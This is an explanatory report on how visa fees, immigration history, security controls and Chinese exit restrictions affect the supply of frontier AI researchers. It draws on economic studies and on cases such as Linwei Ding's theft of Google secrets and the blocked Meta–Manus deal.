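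A university could avoid the OPT fee by hiring its own graduate on an H-1B, since it doesn't have to enter the lottery and would be exempt from the proposed $103,265 fee. The fees would therefore push graduates towards academic jobs and away from companies. The people most likely to leave the country would be good but unproven graduates who want to work in industry, roughly the kind DeepSeek hired to build R1. They would have too little of a record for an O-1 and no employer rich enough to pay the fees.

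The administration has shown little interest in making exceptions for AI. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) reports that when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was asked in July 2025 about the administration's approach to recruiting the world's best AI talent, he largely avoided the question. The fixed four-year stay is not adjusted for the length of a doctorate, and under the OPT proposal a student in a field the government considers vital would cost a university as much as any other student.

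### Why closing works faster than opening

A government can close a step in the visa process within days, as Trump did with the first H-1B fee. This stops anyone about to take that step, including people who have already spent years in training. If DHS began charging for OPT next spring, the first doctoral students affected would have started in about 2021, when nobody had proposed such a fee.

The damage can also continue after the step reopens, because students who went elsewhere while it was closed will not graduate from American programs. In an invented example, 1,000 foreign students a year start a six-year doctorate in the United States, and 750 of each class stay after graduating. The government then closes part of the route for four years. During that time, only 500 of each graduating class can stay, and only 700 new students a year choose to come. In year five the government restores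 the old rules, and new enrollment recovers immediately.

| Years after the closure | New students each year | Graduates each year | Graduates who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 700 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 5–6 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 750 |
| 7–10 | 1,000 | 700 | 525 |
| 11 onwards | 1,000 | 1,000 | 750 |

The country loses 1,000 people while the step is closed. It seems to recover in the first two years after the step reopens, then loses another 900 in years seven to ten, when the smaller classes graduate. A politician who looked only at those first two years would think the problem was over.

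The assumption that the number who stay will fall by a third is not extreme. A policy brief described by the Hoover Institution estimates that recent policies will shrink the route from American universities into scientific and technical jobs by at least that much. The drop in new students is less certain. University departments could give some of the empty places to Americans, which would make the second loss smaller. But foreign students may take years to trust the new rules.

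Even a proposed fee can put students off. A student who starts in autumn 2026 has to guess what OPT will cost in 2032, and she may have an offer from Toronto or Zurich. Xinhua's *U.S. gov't proposes 70,000-USD fees for int'l student work program* (2026) reports that NAFSA, an association of international education professionals, said the OPT plan creates "deep uncertainty" for students. Even if courts stop DHS from collecting one fee, students can't be confident that the next will fail.

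Easing a visa step also has some immediate effect, but only on people who are already trained. If USCIS approved O-1 petitions more readily, a company could bring an experienced researcher from London within months. That would move a researcher from Britain to America without increasing the number in the world. Clearing the green-card queue would add even fewer people to the American workforce at first, because many of those waiting already work in the United States. It would mainly help them change employers or start companies, and would remove one reason to leave.

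Large expansions of skilled immigration are also harder to make, because only Congress can raise the H-1B cap or the limits on green cards. A president can impose a barrier by proclamation, and USCIS can interpret the O-1 criteria more generously. Neufeld points out that the basic system for skilled immigrants predates the internet.

To enlarge the pool itself, a country has to attract people who would not otherwise have trained, and then wait while they train. A student drawn to America by a change announced today could start a doctorate in autumn 2027 and would typically finish in 2033. The student would then need a few more years of work before anyone could trust them to lead part of a large training run.

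## What past openings and closures did

Nobody can yet measure how the new American visa rules will affect AI research. But governments have opened and closed borders to skilled people before, and economists have followed the results, in some cases for decades.

The better studies of migration use natural experiments, in which politics or chance moved some people and not others for reasons unrelated to how their work was going. Comparing companies that hire immigrants with companies that don't is misleading, because the two groups differ in many other ways. American companies with H-1B workers, for example, grow faster and patent more than others, but hiring those workers isn't the only difference between them.

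### Scientists who fled the Nazis

On 7 April 1933, the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants, including university professors, who were "not of Aryan descent". Of the 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities, 93 eventually lost their posts, and 26 of those later worked in the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (2013), Moser, Voena and Waldinger tested whether American invention grew faster in the fields where these 26 were active.

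Moser and colleagues counted patents, which are a good record of invention in chemistry. The German and Austrian chemists had American patents in 166 of the patent office's technology classes. Sixty of those classes included a patent by an émigré, and the other 106 served as the comparison group. The count left out the émigrés' own patents, so any increase had to come from other inventors in America.

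| Patents by American inventors, per class per year | Before 1933 | From 1933 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with an émigré's patent | 149.3 | 287.3 | 138.0 |
| Comparison classes | 218.4 | 248.6 | 30.2 |

The number of patents per class per year rose by about 108 more in the émigrés' fields than in the others. The difference falls to about 75 patents, or 31 percent of the average in the comparison classes, after adjusting for the age of each technology, foreign inventors' activity and companies' patent-pooling agreements.

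The émigrés may have moved into fields that were about to take off anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore made another estimate, based on the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to plan for careers in America. This gave an increase of 71 percent. The figure may be higher because America did not get the strongest chemists or put them in the best fields. Many émigrés went first to Britain, where leading universities were keen to hire the most prominent. Anti-Semitism also kept some chemists out of promising work in America. DuPont turned down Carl Neuberg, sometimes called the father of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

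Both estimates seem too large to be the work of 26 people. Seventy-five extra patents a year in each of 60 classes makes about 4,500 a year, although this counts some patents more than once. Only 13 of the émigrés had any American patents, and together they had 157 over half a century. Younger chemists who had not yet become professors also fled Germany and worked in the same fields, so the estimates partly reflect the work of a much larger group. The estimates also become less precise when the analysis allows for a separate earlier trend in each class. It is fairly certain that the émigrés' arrival increased American invention, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

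The increase was also slow, peaking in the 1950s and early 1960s, two to three decades after the dismissals. It came from new people entering the émigrés' fields, not from established American inventors becoming more productive. Most of the newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. Many of the émigrés' collaborators became active only after 1940, and the people who worked with those collaborators were still unusually productive in the 1960s.

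Germany's loss also lasted. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects on science departments of losing scientists to the dismissals and losing buildings to Allied bombing. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered it by only 0.05. Departments recovered from the loss of buildings but not from the loss of scientists.

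Waldinger also found that losing star scientists did much more damage than losing others. Departments declined for so long mainly because they hired weaker people afterwards. The scientists who remained did not become less productive without their former colleagues, but doctoral students who lost eminent supervisors suffered.

The war in Ukraine is a more recent example of this pattern. In *War and Science in Ukraine*, Ganguli and Waldinger (2023) concluded that the loss of researchers, more than damage to laboratories, explained most of the fall in the country's research output since the war began. They recommend helping scientists stay in research and return after the war.

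### When the number of jobs stays fixed

America gained another group of outstanding scientists when the Soviet Union collapsed, but this time many of the Americans in their fields did worse. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, identified 1,051 Soviet mathematicians who emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 were equal to about 1 percent of the 29,392 mathematicians already active there, but between 1992 and 2008 the average émigré published 20 more papers than the average American.

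Soviet mathematicians had worked almost cut off from the West for decades and had developed different specialities. In the late 1980s they published 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, but only 0.06 for every American paper on statistics. The émigrés therefore competed with some Americans much more than with others. They soon wrote about 12 percent of American papers in the fields where Soviets had published most relative to Americans, and less than 4 percent in the fields where Soviets had published least. Borjas and Doran therefore compared Americans whose earlier work overlapped with Soviet mathematics to those whose work did not.

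Many people expected American mathematicians to benefit from the overlap between their work and Soviet work. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everybody in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had worked a lot on such problems, and a visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, helped him. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled.

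Yet Americans in the Soviet fields published less. On a scale where 0 means no overlap with Soviet work and 1 means complete overlap, moving from 0 to 1 reduced a mathematician's output by 0.13 papers a year. Over the 17 years from 1992 to 2008, that makes

0.13 × 17 ≈ 2.2 papers

or about a third of the 6.8 that the average American published in that time. Hardly anyone's work overlapped completely, though. Among the ten most prolific Americans the highest score was 0.63, and someone with a score of 0.3 would have lost only about 10 percent. The effect was at least as large 10 to 15 years later, perhaps because mathematicians who stop publishing for a few years seldom start again.

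The main cause was probably competition for jobs. Universities had a nearly fixed number of posts, so distinguished émigrés crowded out new American graduates. Unemployment among new mathematics doctorates reached 12 percent in 1991. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help bring in Soviet mathematicians, and all refused. Young mathematicians suffered most. Those at a university that hired an émigré were about 10 percentage points more likely to move, often to a weaker department, while older colleagues were no more likely to move than before.

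The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the drop in Americans' papers, so the total hardly changed. Mathematics may still have gained, because journals have limited space and better papers may have taken the place of worse ones. But the Americans most exposed to the competition also wrote fewer highly cited papers. Those who wrote papers with an émigré escaped that decline, although the émigrés may have picked collaborators who would have done well anyway.

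These results conflict less with the study of chemists than they seem to. Moser and colleagues also found no gain among established inventors. The whole increase they found came from newcomers to the field, who could work in industry as well as in universities. New mathematicians depended mostly on universities, which had no additional posts.

### Visas won and lost by chance

Both groups included some of the best scientists of their time. Most skilled immigrants are good at their jobs but not exceptional. Economists can study them using the H-1B visa lottery, which randomly determines which employers can hire the person they wanted.

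*The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) matched companies that won and lost the visa lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007 with tax records and patents. Each additional visa a company won crowded out about 1.5 other workers there, so winners ended up slightly smaller than losers. The paper's other methods gave figures from 0.7 to 1.5, and the differences may be due to chance, so a fair reading is that companies lost roughly one other worker for each one they gained through the lottery. Some of the workers who missed out presumably found jobs at other companies, which this comparison cannot show.

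Companies that won visas did not patent significantly more, and any gain was modest. Some evidence suggests they made higher profits and paid less per employee. Patenting likely rose little because companies that couldn't get a visa could usually find someone else to do the work. Most applications were for jobs in "systems analysis and programming", and the pay was closest to that of support specialists and technicians, well below that of software engineers.

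For a small company that needs a particular engineer, losing the draw can matter much more. Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner (2021), in *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor*, studied start-ups in four later years when all 85,000 visas went through the draw. The average start-up applied for only 2.5 workers, so some won nearly all the visas they sought and others won none. A start-up whose success rate in the draw was one standard deviation higher was 4.4 percentage points (about 10 percent) more likely to raise outside money within three years. It was also 1.4 points (14 percent) more likely to be bought or go public, and it obtained 5.8 percent more patents.

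The gain in funding was concentrated among the start-ups that offered more than the going wage. This suggests that investors valued the recruits' skills. If these start-ups had only wanted cheap labour, those that paid least should have benefited most.

Dimmock and colleagues also think Doran and colleagues chose a poor lottery to study. In those years the government approved applications in the order they arrived and held a draw only among those that came in on the last day. The 2006 draw covered about 150 visas, or 0.2 percent of the total, and a company that badly wanted somebody would have applied earlier. In addition, 3.8 percent of applicants won the main draw for 2006 and 98 percent won the one for 2007, so each draw left either few winners or few losers to compare.

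These are serious weaknesses, but Doran and colleagues got similar results from methods that did not depend on those two draws, including one that used changes in the cap. Both studies could well be right about the companies they cover. A start-up hiring its ninth employee may depend on that person in a way that a large employer filling a routine post does not. Doran and colleagues' result would then apply to the typical H-1B worker of the time, and would be little evidence about the few who were hard to replace.

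### Work that moves abroad

A large company that can't get a visa for a worker can employ someone in another country instead. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) studies how often American multinationals did this after 2004, when the H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000.

Employers file a request with the Labor Department before applying for an H-1B visa, and these requests are not capped. Glennon could therefore compare how many workers each company wanted with how many visas it received. She linked this to confidential government records of each company's staff abroad. Companies that relied heavily on H-1B workers increased their foreign employment by 27 percent more than other companies did, according to *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Glennon reached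 the same conclusion from later visa lotteries, in which chance decided how short of workers a company was.

On average, a multinational hired 0.4 people abroad for each visa it was refused, and the most international companies hired 0.9. If one of those companies was refused 100 visas and kept its total number of posts the same, it would hire 90 people abroad, leaving about ten of the 100 posts for workers in the United States. The figures don't show whether the people hired abroad were the ones refused visas.

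Most of the new jobs were in China, India and Canada, and research-intensive work was the most affected. Some companies expanded existing offices, while others opened offices in countries where they had none. Microsoft, for example, opened a development centre in Vancouver in 2007 after problems with American visas.

Fewer immigrants could have meant fewer jobs abroad, because immigrants often help their employers set up in their home countries. That effect may exist, but it was evidently weaker than companies' need to hire people somewhere. Start-ups seldom have an office abroad where they can hire instead, and Glennon told the Senate's budget committee that they are more likely to fail when they cannot hire immigrants.

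### Immigrants' share of American innovation

All these studies measure the effect of a particular change. *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States*, by Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues, instead estimates how much of the country's innovation comes from immigrants in total. Patents don't record where an inventor was born, but most people born in America get a Social Security number when young, so someone who first got one as an adult is probably an immigrant.

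Immigrants are an estimated 16 percent of American inventors and produce 23 percent of patents, about one and a half times as many per person as other inventors. Their patents are slightly more valuable than average, accounting for about 25 percent of the total market value, according to a chart in NBER's *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration*.

Immigrants also affect how much their colleagues invent. Bernstein and colleagues followed the collaborators of inventors who died early, an approach similar to that of the study of eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly. Collaborators' output fell more after an immigrant's death than after an American-born inventor's. Adding this indirect effect to immigrants' own patents brings their share of innovation to 32 percent, more than half of it through their American-born collaborators. In the first version of the study, the researchers estimated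 36 percent. The estimate apparently depends on how they divide the credit, though both figures are about a third.

O'Brien cites this estimate in his case against the new visa rules. It is good evidence that immigrants are very important to American research, but it does not mean the United States would have had a third less innovation without them. If fewer immigrants had come, some Americans would have taken their jobs, as some would have in mathematics. The early deaths also show the effect of losing an established colleague, and adding a newcomer could have a much smaller effect.

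*Immigration, Innovation, and Growth* (Terry, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to estimating what would have happened otherwise. It finds that immigration raised local innovation and wages after five years, more than offsetting the initial pressure on wages from having more workers. It estimates that the increase in immigration since 1965 may have raised American innovation and wages by 5 percent. That is much less than a third, but the two figures aren't comparable, because this one covers only the increase since 1965 and includes immigrants of every kind, most of whom never patent anything.

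### How far the results apply to frontier AI

None of these studies covers companies that train frontier models, and each applies better to some parts of the AI industry than to others.

| Study | Condition behind the result | Closest case in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moser and colleagues | Newcomers could draw others into their field over decades | A country building up its research over a generation |
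| Borjas and Doran | Almost no new posts | University posts, and researchers who share a fixed number of chips |
| Doran and colleagues | Workers who were fairly easy to replace | Routine software and support jobs |
| Dimmock and colleagues | A few recruits made up much of the company | Small AI start-ups |
| Glennon | Employers could hire in other countries | Google, OpenAI and other large companies |

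At first sight, frontier companies are nothing like a mathematics department with a fixed number of posts. Anthropic grew more than fivefold in 21 months. But researchers there also need computing time, and a company can run out of chips before it runs out of desks. A simple formula from economics shows how much difference this could make:

Y = N^a × K^(1 − a)

Here Y is research output, N is the number of researchers, K is computing power, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much people matter compared with chips. If a is 0.5, a company that hires 10 percent more researchers without buying chips raises its output by 4.9 percent, and each researcher produces 4.7 percent less than before. If a is 0.2, output rises by 1.9 percent. If the company also buys 10 percent more chips, output rises by 10 percent for either value of a.

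Nobody has a reliable estimate of *a* for frontier research. For now, companies are buying chips very quickly, which should keep crowding-out well below what the mathematicians experienced. If companies' stock of chips grew more slowly, new recruits would increasingly take computing time from other researchers.

The formula also treats all researchers as equally good, which leaves out the main reason for wanting the best ones. Someone who finds a way to train models with 10 percent less computing in effect gives every colleague more chips, while an ordinary researcher running more of the usual experiments uses chips that a colleague could have used. Admitting a few exceptional researchers would therefore help a company short of chips much more than simply admitting more people, if anyone could identify the exceptional ones in advance.

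*The returns to physical capital* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) links the quick recovery of the bombed universities Waldinger studied to the kind of equipment they had lost, which was mostly generic and easy to buy again. The most advanced AI chips are often in short supply, and a frontier company needs billions of dollars' worth of them. Waldinger's evidence therefore doesn't show that people matter more than chips.

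The way German departments declined is more relevant. Good researchers want good colleagues, so a group that loses its best people may struggle to replace them. A rich company can break this cycle with money, as Meta did when it rebuilt its AI group in less than a year. A university usually can't, so a closure that drives away professors could harm researcher training long after companies have recovered.

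The delay may also be shorter in AI than it was for the chemists. Code and model weights spread much faster than laboratory methods did in the 1930s, and part of the chemists' delay was the time patents took to issue, which averaged 3.3 years. An invention from 1933 would typically have appeared in the data only in 1936, so a politician who judged the émigrés' effect after three years would have seen almost nothing. But anyone could learn from the chemists' patents, which were public, whereas frontier companies keep their methods secret, so a newcomer's knowledge would reach outsiders mainly when people change employers.

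The H-1B lottery results from 2006 and 2007 are the least useful for judging policy on elite researchers. If only a few hundred people can lead part of a training run, a company can't replace one of them with another applicant at the going rate. The lottery now also gives better-paid jobs more entries, so the typical H-1B worker will probably be more skilled than the support staff of 2006. The start-up results are closer to the case of AI, but a start-up that wants to train a frontier model also needs a great deal of computing power, which a visa does not provide.

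Glennon's findings probably apply best to the largest companies. Google DeepMind is based in London, and OpenAI has employed staff there and in Zurich. A researcher in London, Zurich or Toronto can run experiments on chips in Texas. These companies are likely to behave more like the multinationals that hired 0.9 people abroad for each refusal than like the average multinational. They would probably choose different countries, though, since an American company is unlikely to do its most secret model research in China.

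Moving the work abroad still has drawbacks. People share tacit knowledge best when they work side by side, and a researcher in Zurich finishes the day about when colleagues in San Francisco start theirs. A company may also want to keep its most sensitive projects at headquarters. But it would still get most of what it wanted from the person it hired.

The United States would lose more than the company would, because the researcher would pay taxes, teach colleagues and be more likely to found a start-up in Britain or Switzerland. American policymakers could easily miss this loss, because the models would still carry an American company's name. Britain would gain, but perhaps less than it hoped, because non-competes there slow the spread of know-how between companies.

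## Security limits on who may work, travel and publish

The chemists who fled Germany took their knowledge with them, and American industry gained from it for decades. Governments now worry that AI researchers will take knowledge to a rival in the same way. A foreign researcher who helps an American company train a better model may later go home with what they learned there, and the most useful recruits have the most knowledge to take. The United States mainly restricts which foreigners may enter and what they may see once they arrive, while China has begun to restrict which of its own AI staff may leave.

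### American controls before a theft

Donald Trump signed Proclamation 10043 in May 2020, and Joe Biden left it in force. It bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have studied at, worked for or taken money from an institution that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of turning civilian research to military use. Undergraduates are exempt, and so are people in fields that would not contribute to military-civil fusion. The government has not published a list of institutions, but most observers believe the ban covers seven universities with close ties to the defence industry, among them Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, which also train large numbers of ordinary computer scientists.

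In 2021 CSET researchers estimated that the proclamation could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and engineering in a normal year. The State Department refused 1,964 visas under it in fiscal year 2021. The number of refusals probably understates the effect, because a Beihang graduate who expects to be refused may never apply.

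A second control, the "deemed export" rule, applies inside the workplace. Under this rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if both people are in California. If a chip design company hires a Chinese citizen, for example, it has to classify the technology the job involves and check whether sending that technology to China would require a licence. If it would, the company applies to the Commerce Department and keeps the recruit away from the relevant files and meetings until the licence arrives.

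The rule does not cover published research, US citizens or green card holders. A Chinese engineer therefore remains subject to it during the years spent waiting for a green card. The rule also applies much more clearly to chip design than to knowledge of how to train language models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a separate rule to control the unpublished weights (the trained parameters) of the most powerful models, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule.

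Consular officers can also send a visa application to Washington for other agencies to check. The harm this does depends partly on how quickly the agencies work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that these checks took an average of 67 days for science students and scholars in 2003, but about 15 by November 2004, after officials improved the process. Policy can also change faster than students can plan for. In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, promised to "aggressively revoke" visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

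### The Linwei Ding case

Prosecution begins only after somebody has taken something. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began copying its secrets three years later, while an early-stage Chinese company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The documents described systems engineers' work, namely the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models.

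Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Without telling Google, he discussed becoming the start-up's chief technology officer, then founded his own company and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, and wrote that he planned to help make China's computing power internationally competitive.

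In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts each of stealing trade secrets and economic espionage (Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026)). The espionage counts required proof that he knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the seven espionage convictions. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give the government secrets, only that "he developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

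The theft convictions stood, and each carried up to ten years in prison, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day, with nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his company and MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor in start-ups, along with three of its funds and affiliates. The department used a 2023 law that covers people who take part in or benefit from significant trade-secret theft, so the sanctions did not require an espionage conviction.

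Ding's case is a poor argument for stricter visa checks, because he seems to have formed his intention in 2022, and no consular officer could have detected it in 2019. Visa checks would not have stopped Chenguang Gong either. Gong, an engineer, took more than 3,600 files from a company near Los Angeles, including technology for detecting nuclear missile launches. He received 46 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice. He was a citizen of both the United States and China, so he needed neither a visa nor a deemed-export licence. Both men copied files in bulk, which an employer can monitor regardless of an employee's nationality.

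Courts are also slow, and they reach people in America much more easily than companies in China. Walter Liew received a 15-year prison sentence in 2014 for stealing secrets from the chemical company DuPont. The case against Pangang, the Chinese state-owned group that allegedly wanted them, lasted 15 years before prosecutors dropped it in July 2026. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, by the law firm Sidley, describes criminal court as often the hardest and most expensive place to get a result against foreign competitors.

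### The China Initiative

The Justice Department tried a broader approach in November 2018 with the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute espionage and trade-secret theft. Prosecutors increasingly charged academics with a different offence, hiding from American grant agencies that they had Chinese jobs or funding. In 2021 *MIT Technology Review* compiled a database of 77 cases and found that 130 of the 148 defendants, or 88 percent, were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted. The rest had not all been acquitted, since some cases were still open and some defendants were in China.

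Several of the cases brought against academics under the US Justice Department's China Initiative failed. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee. The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led the department's review of it, said he had found no racial bias in the department's decisions, but that grouping the cases under the name "China Initiative" had contributed to a harmful perception of bias.

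Fear was widespread among scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 of them between December 2021 and March 2022. Of those surveyed, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 percent now avoided applying for them. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars helped with the survey, and worried people had more reason to answer, so the true shares may be lower. Many who had thought about leaving may also never do so.

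A 2024 brief from Stanford University, based on the affiliations listed on scientists' papers, counted 900 scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. The share of them who went to China rose from 48 to 67 percent. Departures grew by 75 percent after the programme began in 2018, but they were already rising, and the pandemic and better jobs in China must account for part of the later increase. The count covers all sciences, so it is weak evidence about AI alone.

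Comparing groups of scientists gives better evidence about causes. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied the National Institutes of Health's investigations into foreign ties, which began in the same year as the China Initiative. In a sample of more than 113,000 American scientists, they compared those who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues elsewhere abroad. After 2018, the scientists with collaborators in China became less productive relative to the others, especially when papers were weighted by impact. The fall was larger in fields where collaboration with China had been more common.

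The effect on students may matter more for AI. In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Flynn, Glennon and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019. Those who attended became 4 percent less likely to stay afterwards. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. The study measures the effect of political tension in general, so it can't separate the effect of the prosecutions from that of tariffs or hostile speeches.

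The security concern is still real. *Picking Flowers, Making Honey*, a 2018 study by Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that China's armed forces had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to foreign universities since 2007, and that some hid whom they worked for. China's intelligence law also obliges citizens to help the security services when asked, which could put pressure on a researcher with no wish to spy. But the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, listed 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States between 2000 and 2023, and nearly half involved hacking, which doesn't require a visa.

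### China's limits on leaving

China's controls on AI staff began informally. In March 2025 officials reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, for fear of leaks and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. The Information reported the same month that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some researchers' passports. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had begun requiring people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval for foreign trips (Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026)). Reuters could not immediately verify this, and it is not known how many people are affected or how often officials refuse.

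The formal rules are easier to check because the Chinese government published them. Since 15 September 2026, officials have been able to stop a citizen from leaving the country for breaking technology import or export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. A citizen who commits a crime abroad that endangers national security can lose the right to leave again for six months to three years after returning, according to *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026).

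China's immigration agency says ordinary travel, study and business are unaffected. *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (Global Times, 2026), a state newspaper's reply to Western coverage, cites an unnamed professor who argues that the technology clause applies only when somebody has both broken a rule and created a risk. It also notes that the State Department can refuse an American a passport on national-security grounds. The clause is fairly narrow as written, but a researcher who explains a method to a foreign colleague may not know whether this counts as exporting technology, and the officials who decide whether it is dangerous have strong reasons to be cautious.

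Another set of rules, in force since July, restricts companies from sending technical staff abroad as part of foreign investments, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. The rules close a route that a small company had just tried to take.

### Manus and its founders

Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, moved its office from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company, reportedly for $2 billion, and close its operations in China. Chinese authorities opened a review because Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, according to Fortune (2026).

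In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules, then told them they could travel within China but not leave it (Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country as it reviews sale* (2026)). Reuters and Bloomberg both relied on a *Financial Times* report that cited people with knowledge of the matter, so the three reports count as one source.

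In April the agency ordered the companies to undo the deal. The one-sentence order gave no reasons and referred to the Manus "project" instead of naming a legal entity. The law firm O'Melveny concludes that a company whose technology or founders come from China will not be protected by moving its headquarters abroad. By June early investors, including Tencent, were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion and considering a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In September Manus resumed independent operations under its founders (TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026)).

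China kept both the people and the technology from Meta, but the case gave other founders who hope to sell to a foreign company a reason to start abroad and stay there. A Chinese researcher in Pittsburgh who is thinking of going home, as Yang Zhilin did, has to consider that it may be hard to leave again. China keeps most of its young researchers anyway, so it may consider this a minor loss. But it risks deterring experienced researchers from returning, and they bring know-how that it cannot get from papers.

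### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

Limits on publishing are harder to justify on security grounds, because anyone can read a published paper. The sanctions rule that NeurIPS briefly adopted in March 2026 would have shut out researchers at companies such as Huawei, SenseTime and Hikvision, according to Caixin Global (2026). The organisers first said the law required the rule. But the Treasury office that runs American sanctions had said in 2004 that ordinary peer review and copy-editing were allowed, though rewriting a paper or co-authoring it with a sanctioned party might not be.

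The China Computer Federation called on its members to stop submitting and reviewing papers, and the Chinese Association of Automation made a similar call. The organisers dropped the rule after four days and said they had meant to apply only a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorists, according to The Wire China (2026).

The damage continued after the rule ended. Some scientists refused to help run the reviews, including Jiang Nan, a professor at the University of Illinois who had reviewed for NeurIPS every year since 2020. The conference can't easily replace such people, because about two-fifths of its authors work in China. Had the rule stayed, American researchers would also have missed work that Huawei was willing to show them for free. The boycott hurt China in a similar way, since young scientists who stay away miss the chance to question other researchers about their papers.

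### Qian Xuesen

Critics of such limits often cite Qian Xuesen, who came from China to study in the United States in 1935. He became a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and questioned captured German rocket engineers for the American military in 1945. In 1950 the authorities withdrew his security clearance because they suspected he had been a communist. When he tried to leave for China, they detained him, seized his papers, and kept him in the country for five years so that his knowledge would go out of date.

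Qian Xuesen left the United States for China in 1955, after talks in which China released American prisoners. Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the Navy, called his expulsion "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian went on to lead much of China's missile programme, which fired a nuclear-armed missile in 1966 and launched a satellite in 1970.

The case shows that excluding one person can greatly harm a country, but not how often this happens, because people remember Qian for what he achieved afterwards and forget the suspects who achieved little. It is also unclear how much later China would have had missiles without him, since the Soviet Union supplied designs and advisers until 1960. The five-year wait is perhaps more useful to study. It made the secrets Qian knew older but did not reduce his ability to organise a large research programme, which was what China lacked.

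### Thefts prevented and people lost

Even an accurate screening system excludes far more honest people than thieves when thieves are rare. Suppose 5,000 researchers apply to come and ten of them would steal something serious. A check that catches eight of the ten but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would also exclude about 250 honest people. If an honest researcher is worth V to the country and a theft costs it L, the check is worthwhile only if

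8 × L > 250 × V

so a theft would have to cost about 31 times as much as losing one researcher. If only one of the 5,000 were a thief, the figure would be about 310. The formula is also slightly too kind to the check, because it ignores what a rival gains when the excluded people go to work there.

Nobody knows the real number of thieves, even to within a factor of ten. Some quantities in the calculation can be measured much more accurately than others.

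| Quantity | How well it can be measured |
|---|---|
| Visas refused | Well, when the government publishes its counts |
| Researchers who leave | Fairly well, from their papers, though the reason is hard to establish |
| Students who never apply | Roughly, by comparing countries and groups |
| Thefts that happened | Partly, since proven cases leave out undetected ones |
| Thefts prevented | Hardly at all |
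| Value of stolen know-how | Poorly; Ding's $190,000 in restitution is no guide to what Google's secrets were worth |

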